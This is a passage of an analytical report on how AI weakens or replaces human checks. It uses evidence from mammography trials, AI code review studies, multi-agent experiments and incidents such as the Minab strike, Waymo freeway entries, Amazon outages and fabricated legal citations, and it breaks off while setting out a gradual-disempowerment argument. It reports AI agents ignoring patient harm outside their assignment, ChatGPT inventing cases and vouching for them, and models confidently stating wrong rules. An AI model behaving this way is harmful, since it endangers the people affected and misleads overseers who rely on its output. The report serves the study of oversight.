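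Firms expect the problem to grow. In the UK survey, 40% of respondents rated dependence on critical suppliers a high or severe concern, and 63% expected it to be at that level within one to three years. The respondents making this forecast know their own systems well but may not know what their competitors use.

The UK has started to act on supplier risk. The Treasury has designated four companies as critical to the financial system: Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Regulators were due to begin overseeing them in July 2026. The list doesn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, and the oversight concerns resilience, so it focuses more on outages than on flawed credit scores.

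### Mistakes that nobody notices

When many firms depend on the same AI, they can share a wrong judgement for years without noticing, because every system seems to be working. An outage is easier to notice because staff see an error message, the firm switches to its fallback and the supplier starts looking for the fault.

Suppose ten banks use the same model to estimate the risk of a new kind of business loan. The model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default, but the true figure is 4%. A cautious manager at one bank who checks with the other nine will find the same estimate and may take this as confirmation. If the banks had used separate models, some might have predicted 5%, and the disagreement would have given the manager a reason to investigate. The error also becomes more harmful as the banks compete to lend to borrowers who look safer than they are.

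Even without modern AI, lenders' methods of assessing credit converged, then failed together when economic conditions changed. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who compared the converging methods to a single crop that one unexpected pest can destroy.

However, a shared mistake can be easier to find if someone pools the results. If each bank makes 100 of these loans, it expects two defaults but gets four. That would happen by luck about one time in seven even if the model were right. Across all ten banks, there are 40 defaults instead of 20, which is very unlikely to be luck unless a recession or something similar hit many borrowers at once. Hedden and Raghavan similarly think discrimination is easier to detect when everyone's results come directly from one algorithm.

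But somebody has to do the pooling, and the supplier may not see which loans go bad, while each bank sees only its own loans. Banks also know little about the models they buy. In the UK survey, only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their suppliers' AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts.

### Data that regulators could collect

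Regulators could measure much of this risk before a disaster. At a minimum, they would need a list of which model and cloud provider each firm uses for each important task. The list would also need to include the companies those suppliers depend on, because a bank that buys from two AI companies may not know that both rent the same computing centre.

AI companies could publish how many hours each service was down and what caused each failure. Researchers could then compare how long several services were down at once with how long they would be expected to be if they failed independently, after allowing for busy periods. This comparison would need more data than the outages of one morning in September.

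Regulators also need to know how quickly losses grow as more firms fail. They could ask a group of banks to work without their main AI supplier on the same day, with the service on standby in case anything went wrong. If the banks all have the same backup supplier, testing them one at a time would miss the risk that they overload it when they all switch at once.

A regulator needs a different test for wrong judgements. It could give every bank's system, and some experienced loan officers, the same old loan applications with known outcomes and compare how much their mistakes overlap. For trading systems, it could run each one through the same simulated market crash and count how many would sell. If nearly all of them would, the regulator would have a reason to act even if no supplier had ever had an outage.

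## What is lost with the second human check, and whether AI can replace it

A second person who repeats part of a job can catch a mistake even when every AI on the market makes it. Many software companies have another programmer read new code before it goes into use, much as breast screening programmes have a second radiologist read each mammogram. Whether AI can safely replace this second person depends on which mistakes they catch and whether an AI would catch them too.

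### What a second person finds

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers more than 250,000 mammograms from a Danish region. The first reader alone detected 63.7% of the cancers that doctors confirmed within two years. Two readers, with arbitration when they disagreed, detected 73.9% without raising more false alarms. The second reading therefore caught 28% of the cancers the first reader had missed.

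Two equally good readers whose misses were independent would together have missed 13% of the cancers, rather than the 26% that were missed. In the formula for what gets past two checkers, the Danish result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. This probably overstates how correlated their misses were, because some tumours grew after the scan, so nobody could have seen them, and an arbitrator may sometimes have overruled a reader who was right. Two radiologists' misses still seem far from independent.

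The second reading rarely changes anything for a given woman. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings. Double reading also still misses many cancers. Germany's programme, which uses it, detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

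The figures for code are more limited. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) cites a study of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. In that study, 45.1% of the accepted pull requests written by Claude Code needed additional changes. Some of these changes were presumably matters of taste, so the figure doesn't show how many bugs would otherwise have reached users.

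In scientific peer review, each additional reviewer raises many new points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) compared reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in a second reviewer's report, so an editor who dropped one of two reviewers would lose most of that person's criticisms. But many of the criticisms were requests or suggestions, and two reviewers would probably overlap more on outright errors.

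### Catching problems nobody asked about

A person who redoes a task sometimes notices an unrelated problem. In a large Swedish breast cancer screening trial, radiologists recalled five women with enlarged lymph nodes who turned out to have lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Four were in the group with two readers, and one was in the group whose scans mostly had one reader and an AI. The second reader may explain the difference, but five cases are too few to tell. The researchers left all five women out of the main analysis because they didn't have breast cancer. That was reasonable, but it means a trial can have excellent results that don't account for incidental findings.

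The software engineering researchers Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius reported in 2009 that about three-quarters of the defects code reviewers found did not affect the program's visible behavior. These defects made the code harder to understand or change, which could cause a later programmer to make a mistake. A human reviewer also learns how the code works, so a second person can help when it breaks.

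AI reviewers make incidental catches of their own. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and experts judged about 82% of these to be correct. The experts rated these criticisms as highly significant slightly less often than those that human reviewers had also made.

It is hard to say how much safety depends on catches like these, because nobody knows in advance what to count. An employer comparing an AI with a second person will naturally test both on the stated task. If the AI finds 5% more tumours, it will score better, but the comparison will leave out anything else the second person used to notice.

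### How an extra checker can backfire

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that redundancy can make a system less safe, and that hiring more guards may not make a nuclear site more secure. Each extra guard could help a thief from the inside. If each has a 0.1% chance of doing so, a site with ten guards has about a 1% chance of employing at least one who would. Guards may also put in less effort when they know that others are on duty, and managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks, which offsets the extra safety.

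All three can happen with ordinary checking. An AI reviewer with permission to edit code can introduce a bug. A tired radiologist may rely on the other reader, which is easy in the Swedish region that ran the screening trial, where the second reader can see the first reader's verdict. A software company may release changes faster because it has two reviewers.

Adding a second checker lets more defects through only if it makes both people considerably more careless. Suppose someone working alone misses 10% of defects. If two people's misses are independent, each would have to miss more than 32% for the pair to let more defects through than the person working alone. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the threshold falls to 22%. At 0.56, the correlation from the Danish figures, it is only 16%. Sagan's argument is therefore strongest where two checkers already tend to miss the same things.

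In the Danish study, two readers found more cancers than the first reader alone, but the first reader knew that a colleague would also read the scan. The study can't rule out that this knowledge lowered the first reader's detection rate. Someone who expected to be the only reader might have detected more than 63.7% of cancers. To find out, a programme would have to remove the second reader and tell the first reader that no one else would check the scan.

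### The Swedish mammography trial

The best test so far is the Swedish trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either AI-supported reading or standard double reading without AI. In the AI-supported group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of scans would get each score.

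| AI score | Rough share of scans | Radiologists | What they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 70% | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | 20% | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | 10% | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |

The radiologists read each scan before turning on the software's marks, though they could see the scan's score from the start. For the riskiest 1% of scans, they were instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone, and they could refer a difficult one to a meeting of two radiologists. The software failed to process 342 scans, which went to two readers as before.

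*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the readings, recalls and cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the cancers that appeared between screenings.

| | With AI, mostly one radiologist | Two radiologists without AI |
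|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and recalled practically the same share of healthy women. The AI-supported group had 12% fewer cancers between screenings, but this difference could be chance, since the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. That range rules out an increase of 20% or more, which was the study's aim.

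The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer between screenings. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, that reduction should have been much larger. Many were probably slow-growing. The next screening would have found some of these anyway, and others might never have caused harm. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which is when treatment works best. But as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

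The trial also took the second reader away from most scans at the same time as it gave the remaining reader an AI. The results show that this exchange worked well, but not that the second reader had contributed nothing, because two radiologists with AI on every scan might have found still more.

*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* allows a rough estimate of what the second reader would still catch. It applied a similar ten-point AI score to 949 cancers found by double reading in Norway. The AI scored 69 of them below 10, so in Sweden only one radiologist would have read those scans. In 21 of those 69, only one of the two Norwegian radiologists had thought the scan suspicious. A single reader would miss about half of the 21, or roughly 1% of all the cancers found, which is much smaller than the Swedish gain.

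A British study supports the same conclusion. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated replacing the second reader with Google's mammography AI, using past scans from five screening services. Reading time fell by 32% and detection rose by 17.7%. The researchers then ran the AI on new scans at 12 sites, without affecting anyone's care, and had to adjust its threshold because the new data differed from the old. A programme that uses AI to select which scans get a second reader would need to detect such a shift quickly.

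The Swedish radiologists were in good practice. Most had read screening scans for more than five years. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so they worked without AI in about half of their sessions. Supporters of the third view recommend similar regular practice without AI. A programme that uses AI every day, and whose new radiologists never train without it, could do worse over ten years.

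Such a programme would also have trouble going back to two human readers. In the trial, each woman's scan needed about 1.15 readings with AI and 2.07 without. At those rates, if the AI stopped working, the programme would immediately need 80% more reading time from a staff it had probably reduced.

### AI that reviews AI's work

In software, the second checker is increasingly another AI. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 248,641 pull requests on the code-sharing website GitHub that an AI agent had written and an AI had also reviewed. In more than four-fifths of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. The data don't cover human reviews, so people may have checked these changes too. But if AI is the only reviewer, using the same product is less promising than using a different one, given the earlier findings that related models share errors and overrate each other's answers.

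*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model makes a better second reviewer. The experiment used 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each with five planted errors. The reviewers saw only the finished work. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

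The experiment can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a more capable one, because GPT-5.4 was also the better reviewer. One GPT-5.4 review found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and the gap of 4 percentage points could be chance.

The result may also overstate the mixed pair's advantage. Across repeated runs, pairs with one review from each model found between 45% and 57% of the errors, so the headline figure comes from the top of the range. Pairs of Claude reviews found between 30% and 43%. Software matched findings to planted errors, partly by comparing keywords in Korean. In the run behind the headline figure, Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, so the software may have missed some of its correct findings.

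Even the mixed pair's misses were not independent. Claude missed 94 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and they both missed 65 of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed 54. The correlation between their misses was about 0.31, lower than the 0.56 for the Danish radiologists, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

Zietsman (2026) gives two examples that show when a different model helps. One program had swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jets and for piston aircraft. Claude approved it in all five of its reviews and confidently presented the swapped values as the real rule, while Google's Gemini caught the swap every time. The other program let a hospital record an external cause, such as a fall, as a patient's main diagnosis, which the official coding guidelines forbid. Four AI reviewers checked it five times each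 and always missed the error, but a test based on the guidelines caught it. Zietsman's tests had an unfair advantage because their author knew where the bugs were. But if no model has learned a rule and the code doesn't reveal it, more AI reviews won't help. The reviewer needs the written rule or help from a person who has worked in a hospital.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested newer reviewers in November 2026. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a popular tool for building websites. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. The best of them, Opus 5.5 at high effort, still accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes (45%). It rejected only two of the 35 correct ones. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, accepted 78%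 of the wrong changes at low effort.

The reviewers may be better than this suggests. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stricter test checks, so the reviewers may have been right to accept some of them. A reviewer that stops half of the wrong changes is also worth having at 12 cents a review. If 16.7% of incoming changes are wrong, as in the Django data, and Opus 5.5 reviews them at high effort, 8.8% of the accepted changes would be wrong.

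Running the same reviewer again would probably add little, though. Opus reviewed 20 of the changes a second time and gave the same verdict on every one. Song's Claude reviews varied much more from run to run, perhaps because a list of errors can vary in more ways than a yes-or-no verdict.

AI reviewers seem to do better when someone tells them what kind of flaw to look for. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) had five models write code for security-sensitive tasks and used Z3, a program that reasons mathematically, to prove that some of the code was vulnerable. They then gave 89 of the vulnerable pieces back to the models that had written them for a security review, and the models recognised 70 as vulnerable. Telling the models to write secure code had lowered the share of vulnerable code only from 64.8% to 60.8%. A separate review can therefore be useful even when the same model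 writes and reviews the code.

But Blain and Noiseux included no safe code for comparison, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89. Mistral Large flagged all 17 pieces of its own code, so it could be a good reviewer or one that flags everything. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now.

The peer review study suggests that one AI and one person may be a better pair than two AIs. Kim, Yoon and colleagues measured how often two reviewers made the same criticism. The overlap was 21% for two AIs from different companies, 3% for two people, and 5% for an AI and a person. An editor who replaced one of three human reviewers with an AI would therefore keep most of the variety of criticism. If the editor replaced all three, the AIs would make only about 46% of the criticisms that the people would have made. Part of this loss comes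 from the study's design, because the researchers limited each AI to five criticisms but set no limit for the people.

### Who is responsible for the whole

People are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Sagan makes a similar point about guards who rely on each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something like this in teams of AI agents.

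In the main task, either one agent or a team of nine built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager that divided the work among eight programmers. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No design could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

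The teams' software generally missed more sepsis cases than a single agent's software. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' detection rate was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. But on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a company can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on another task.

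Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI read the agents' records and note whether any agent tested the complete software, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. An agent in charge of one part would see a problem elsewhere and leave it alone, which is sensible for a worker with a narrow assignment but dangerous if every worker has one. Once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap between teams and single agents fell from 24 points to 4. The behaviours explained the gap less well on the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of it in only one model.

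More review didn't reliably help. The researchers tried giving every programmer its own reviewer, having programmers review each other, having the manager review everything, and telling the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of this consistently brought the teams up to the level of a single agent.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished software and could change any part of it. On average, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements at the start, and only this combination reliably matched a single agent on the sepsis task.

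These results support Sagan's worry about extra checkers, but they also suggest that a company could keep an added AI reviewer and make one person or AI responsible for the finished product. The evidence covers only Claude models, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model. A safety lead can also make mistakes, which may go uncaught if the other agents leave safety to the lead.

### The comparisons still missing

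A screening programme could find out what the second radiologist still adds by comparing three arrangements: two radiologists without AI, one with AI, and two with AI. The Swedish trial has already compared arrangements close to the first two. The difference between one and two radiologists with AI matters most for staffing. Radiologists could also record anything they noticed other than breast cancer.

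The study would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as in the Swedish trial, to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings. A national programme could run a study this large by introducing AI region by region in random order. It could then track deaths and late-stage cancers for long enough to include radiologists who had trained with AI from the start.

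For code, Song suggests varying the writer, the reviewer and the information the reviewer sees separately. Several models would each write programs, then review their own and each other's. To separate the effect of using different models from the effect of ability, researchers could pair models that find the same number of errors alone, then check whether two different models together find more errors than one model reviewing twice. The test should include correct code, so that a reviewer can't do well by rejecting everything. It should also include real bugs that surfaced after release, because planted ones may be easier to find.

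Experienced programmers should review the same code, either in pairs or alone with an AI. If one person and an AI found as many problems as two people, including problems they weren't told to look for, an employer would lose little by dropping the second person. If the AI matched people only on the bugs it was told to look for, the employer would have good reason to keep a second person wherever an unexpected problem could do serious harm. In either case, having two people check a random 5% of the work would be a cheap way to notice if the AI's performance relative to a second person changed.

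## What accidents in deployed systems show

Experiments test one safety check at a time, whereas in an accident several fail together during ordinary work. A thorough investigation can establish how they failed, but few accidents involving AI have had one. A thoroughly investigated crash from before modern AI is therefore a useful standard for judging the other accidents.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Search teams took nearly two years to recover the flight recorders. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, used them to reconstruct the last minutes of the flight almost second by second in its final report of July 2012.

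The autopilot was flying at 35,000 feet while two co-pilots monitored it and the captain rested. Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the readings were inconsistent, and the co-pilots had to fly by hand. The false readings lasted about a minute at most, but one co-pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled and its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

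The BEA found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand or dealing with unreliable airspeed readings at high altitude. Airliners normally cruise on autopilot, so ordinary flights had given them little chance to learn. The instruments also misled them. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected the data, which meant that lowering the nose, the right response, could set it off again. Guidance bars on the display may also have encouraged the co-pilot to keep pulling up.

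The investigators also studied more than a dozen earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings and landed safely, which showed that the fault didn't make a crash inevitable. The BEA could therefore recommend specific changes to both training and instruments. This didn't settle who was to blame, and French courts were still hearing the case against Air France and Airbus in late 2025.

### The school in Minab

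On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). About 120 of the dead were children. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System software.

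Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. It can suggest and rank targets, and it cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes. People were still meant to check the targets. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that analysts maintain a list of fixed targets, military lawyers scrutinise it, and reviewers recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike.

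The school in Minab stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, but by 2026 it had its own walls, entrances and playground. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation, that some analysts had noticed these changes but the information never reached the main targeting database. Even a careful reviewer who checked the target against that database would have found a match, so one outdated record could cause both the software and the reviewer to fail.

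The role of AI remains disputed. O'Connor summarises press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled the target list. They say the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that an internet search could have revealed the school. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site. These accounts are compatible, since software may recommend a school as a target because an outdated record written by a person lists it as a barracks.

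Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven also used Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but didn't create targets directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

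The Pentagon has not published its findings. In April, an independent team submitted its conclusions to US Central Command, which ran the campaign. An official told CNN that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers, according to KEYT. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to hold the report back until after the November elections. On 26 November, more than three weeks after the elections, it was still unpublished. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how long anyone spent reviewing this target or what the reviewer saw.

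A shortage of time for review is plausible but hard to judge. If each of 1,000 targets needed an hour, 125 people could check them all in one eight-hour shift. That is a lot of trained reviewers, but possible for the US military. However, Central Command had cut its civilian-casualty team from ten people to one, according to a Politico report that Air Force Times cites. Current and former staff of the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented the deaths.

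The case also does not show that less automation would have saved the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts think an automatic comparison with public maps could flag such errors for a person to review. People have also made mistakes of this kind without AI. In 1988, an overwhelmed crew on the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

### One flaw in every Waymo

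Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they all run closely related software, so they can share the same flaws. In autumn 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Separately, one tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries into work zones an "imminent hazard to public safety".

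Waymo's software does all the driving, so there is no human driver to notice a row of cones. The repair process was the safeguard that failed. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents on 18 May, and that the company had taken corrective steps. Sending one fix to every car helps only if the developer understands the fault well enough to correct it.

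Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to the car website Carscoops. One flaw stopped a whole service, but the company could also take every car off the freeway before anyone was hurt, which would be impossible with a hundred thousand careless drivers.

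Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Human drivers also sometimes follow each other into a badly marked closure, so the three cars on Route 101 don't show how much worse the software is than people at recognising one. The DMV has not published a comparison.

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 exposed a different weakness, Waymo's reliance on remote workers to confirm some of its cars' decisions. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo's cars stopped in the road, some of them blocking junctions. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed.

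The human check worked on ordinary days because few cars needed it at the same time. Suppose each request takes a worker one minute. If 1,000 cars each ask once every ten hours, the company needs two workers. If a power cut makes every car ask once every ten minutes, it needs 100. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That change reduces the backlog of requests, but it also removes a human check during an unusual event, when the software is perhaps most likely to be wrong.

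### Amazon's outages

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious failures in one week. One lasted six hours and locked shoppers out of checkout, account details and prices, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's engineers use AI tools to help change its software, and they remain responsible for what they deploy.

The *Financial Times* saw a briefing note for a meeting about the failures. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note's description of a "trend of incidents" over recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the note, safeguards for some new uses of AI were not fully established. Fortune reports that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

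Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and that AI-written code hadn't caused it. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* quotes the company's explanation that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Even on this account, a person accepted wrong advice from a machine, and the advice came from an outdated source, as in Minab. An engineer who had opened the wiki page might have noticed the date of its last edit, which an agent's summary can leave out.

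A month earlier, the *Financial Times* had linked Amazon's AI tools to a 13-hour disruption at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), Amazon referred to misconfigured access controls and said this can happen with any developer tool. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false".

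Both times, the company responded by adding a human check. AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, and the retail business required senior engineers' approval for AI-assisted changes. This counts against the prediction that employers will steadily remove such checks, though the company added these only after costly failures. It is too early to know how many faults the senior engineers will catch, and they could become less careful if they have to approve hundreds of changes a week.

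### Citations that nobody looked up

In a 2023 injury case in New York, *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and submitted a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. A second lawyer signed the filing without reading the decisions. The first lawyer tried to check one of them by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT said it was. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions and told the court. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

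In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte had a similar problem with a report on a welfare compliance system, which it had written for the Australian government for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a university researcher, noticed that the report cited works that don't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte refunded part of the fee and issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that the team had used a GPT-4o tool. It maintained that the corrections didn't affect the findings or recommendations. A client may reasonably doubt this, since readers rely on the references to judge the findings.

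These cases are unusually clear because a citation either exists or doesn't. They provide little evidence of lost skill, since any lawyer knows how to look up a citation and these lawyers didn't do it. Asking ChatGPT to confirm its own answer was almost no check. The mistakes were found by an opponent who had a strong reason to look for them, and most documents that professionals write with AI have no such reader.

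### Why accidents can't give an error rate

News reports and court records mostly cover cases where the checks failed. If a reviewer had removed the school from the target list, the correction would probably have stayed secret. A list of accidents therefore makes human oversight look useless, however well it works. Suppose an AI system causes 500 accidents in a year. Its overseers may have caught 95% of 10,000 errors, or only 20% of 625. Both leave 500 accidents, so the accident count can't show whether the overseers prevented thousands more or barely helped.

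The number of uses is also usually unknown. Waymo is an exception, because it publishes its mileage. For software, we need to know what share of all changes used AI. If that share is u, and AI-assisted changes caused a share s of the incidents, then

relative risk = s(1 − u) / (u(1 − s))

This is the risk of an AI-assisted change divided by the risk of any other change. Suppose a company has four incidents:

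| Share of changes that used AI | Relative risk if AI was involved in one incident | Relative risk if AI was involved in three |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 | 7 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.75 |

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about how many of the four failures involved AI, and neither has published the share of all changes that AI helped with. If AI helped with 80% of the changes, it could have been involved in three of the four failures and still be safer than working without it. The same three failures would be alarming if it had helped with only 30%. Even with that figure, four incidents would be too few for a firm conclusion.

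Databases of AI incidents are useful for finding cases to investigate, but their entries need checking. The AI Incident Database's *Palantir* page lists the Minab strike based on a single report. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an AI-generated summary in another database, puts the deaths at over 175, well above the UN mission's count. A rise in the number of entries could mean more accidents, more use of AI or more journalists interested in it.

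### Human error and AI error

The OECD entry attributes the Minab strike partly to Maven's recommendations, while Albergotti's headline says humans, not AI, were to blame. Amazon's incident can be classed as an AI error because the agent gave bad advice, or as a human error because an engineer followed that advice and someone had left the wiki out of date. Counts of accidents by type of error can therefore vary widely depending on which cause is chosen.

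Labeling an accident as human error or software failure also affects who is held responsible. A supplier benefits if a person is thought to have made the final decision, and a person who approved a bad recommendation benefits if the software is blamed. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed that a human had made the final decision on Minab. He may well be right, but that doesn't show whether the person had the time or information to decide differently.

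It is more useful to ask which changes would have prevented the accident than to divide the blame into percentages that add up to 100. Such a division makes no sense for Minab because any one of several changes might have been enough, including an updated database, a comparison with recent images, an automatic search of public maps and a slower campaign. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than on whether a human or a machine decides.

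### Skill, shared flaws and second checks

These accidents are stronger evidence for the loss of independence than for the other two ways partial automation can weaken safety. Waymo's cars repeated one mistake because they ran the same software. In Minab, and in the one incident Amazon attributes to AI advice, an outdated record misled both the machine and the person. But none of the accidents shows AI models from different companies making the same mistake, so they don't test the claim that competing models are too alike. The simultaneous outages of AI services don't test it either, because they stopped working rather than giving the same wrong answers.

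The evidence on losing a second worker is weaker. The lawyers and Central Command both formally had a second check, but it failed because nobody consulted an independent source. Central Command's cuts are the only clear example here of an organisation removing people who might have caught a mistake, and the effect of those cuts is unknown.

Accident investigations have barely tested for deskilling. Air France 447 comes closest, but the co-pilots had never received the relevant training, which is nearer to never-skilling. In the AI cases, no published inquiry has measured whether the overseers had become worse at their jobs. To find out, an investigator would need to know how often the overseer had recently done the task without AI, and how many planted errors they had caught before the accident. Few employers outside aviation keep such records.

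The lack of accidents clearly caused by never-skilling is not very reassuring yet, because most professionals who now check language models' work learned their jobs before ChatGPT came out.

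## Whether these risks can grow into a catastrophe

The worst accidents so far have killed hundreds of people. Some researchers think weaker human checks could eventually lead to something much worse, such as a long failure of essential services across a whole country, or a permanent loss of people's control over their own societies. Nothing like this has happened, so these researchers are extrapolating from smaller effects, only some of which have been measured.

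### Losing influence without a sudden event

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they can't function without people. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because the institutions need their work. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to educate its citizens, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

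The argument has six steps:

1. Institutions serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so because people steer them and because they depend on human work and thinking.
3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI pursues it more effectively than people did.
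5. Trouble spreads between institutions. A company that AI has made rich can lobby for weaker rules, for instance.
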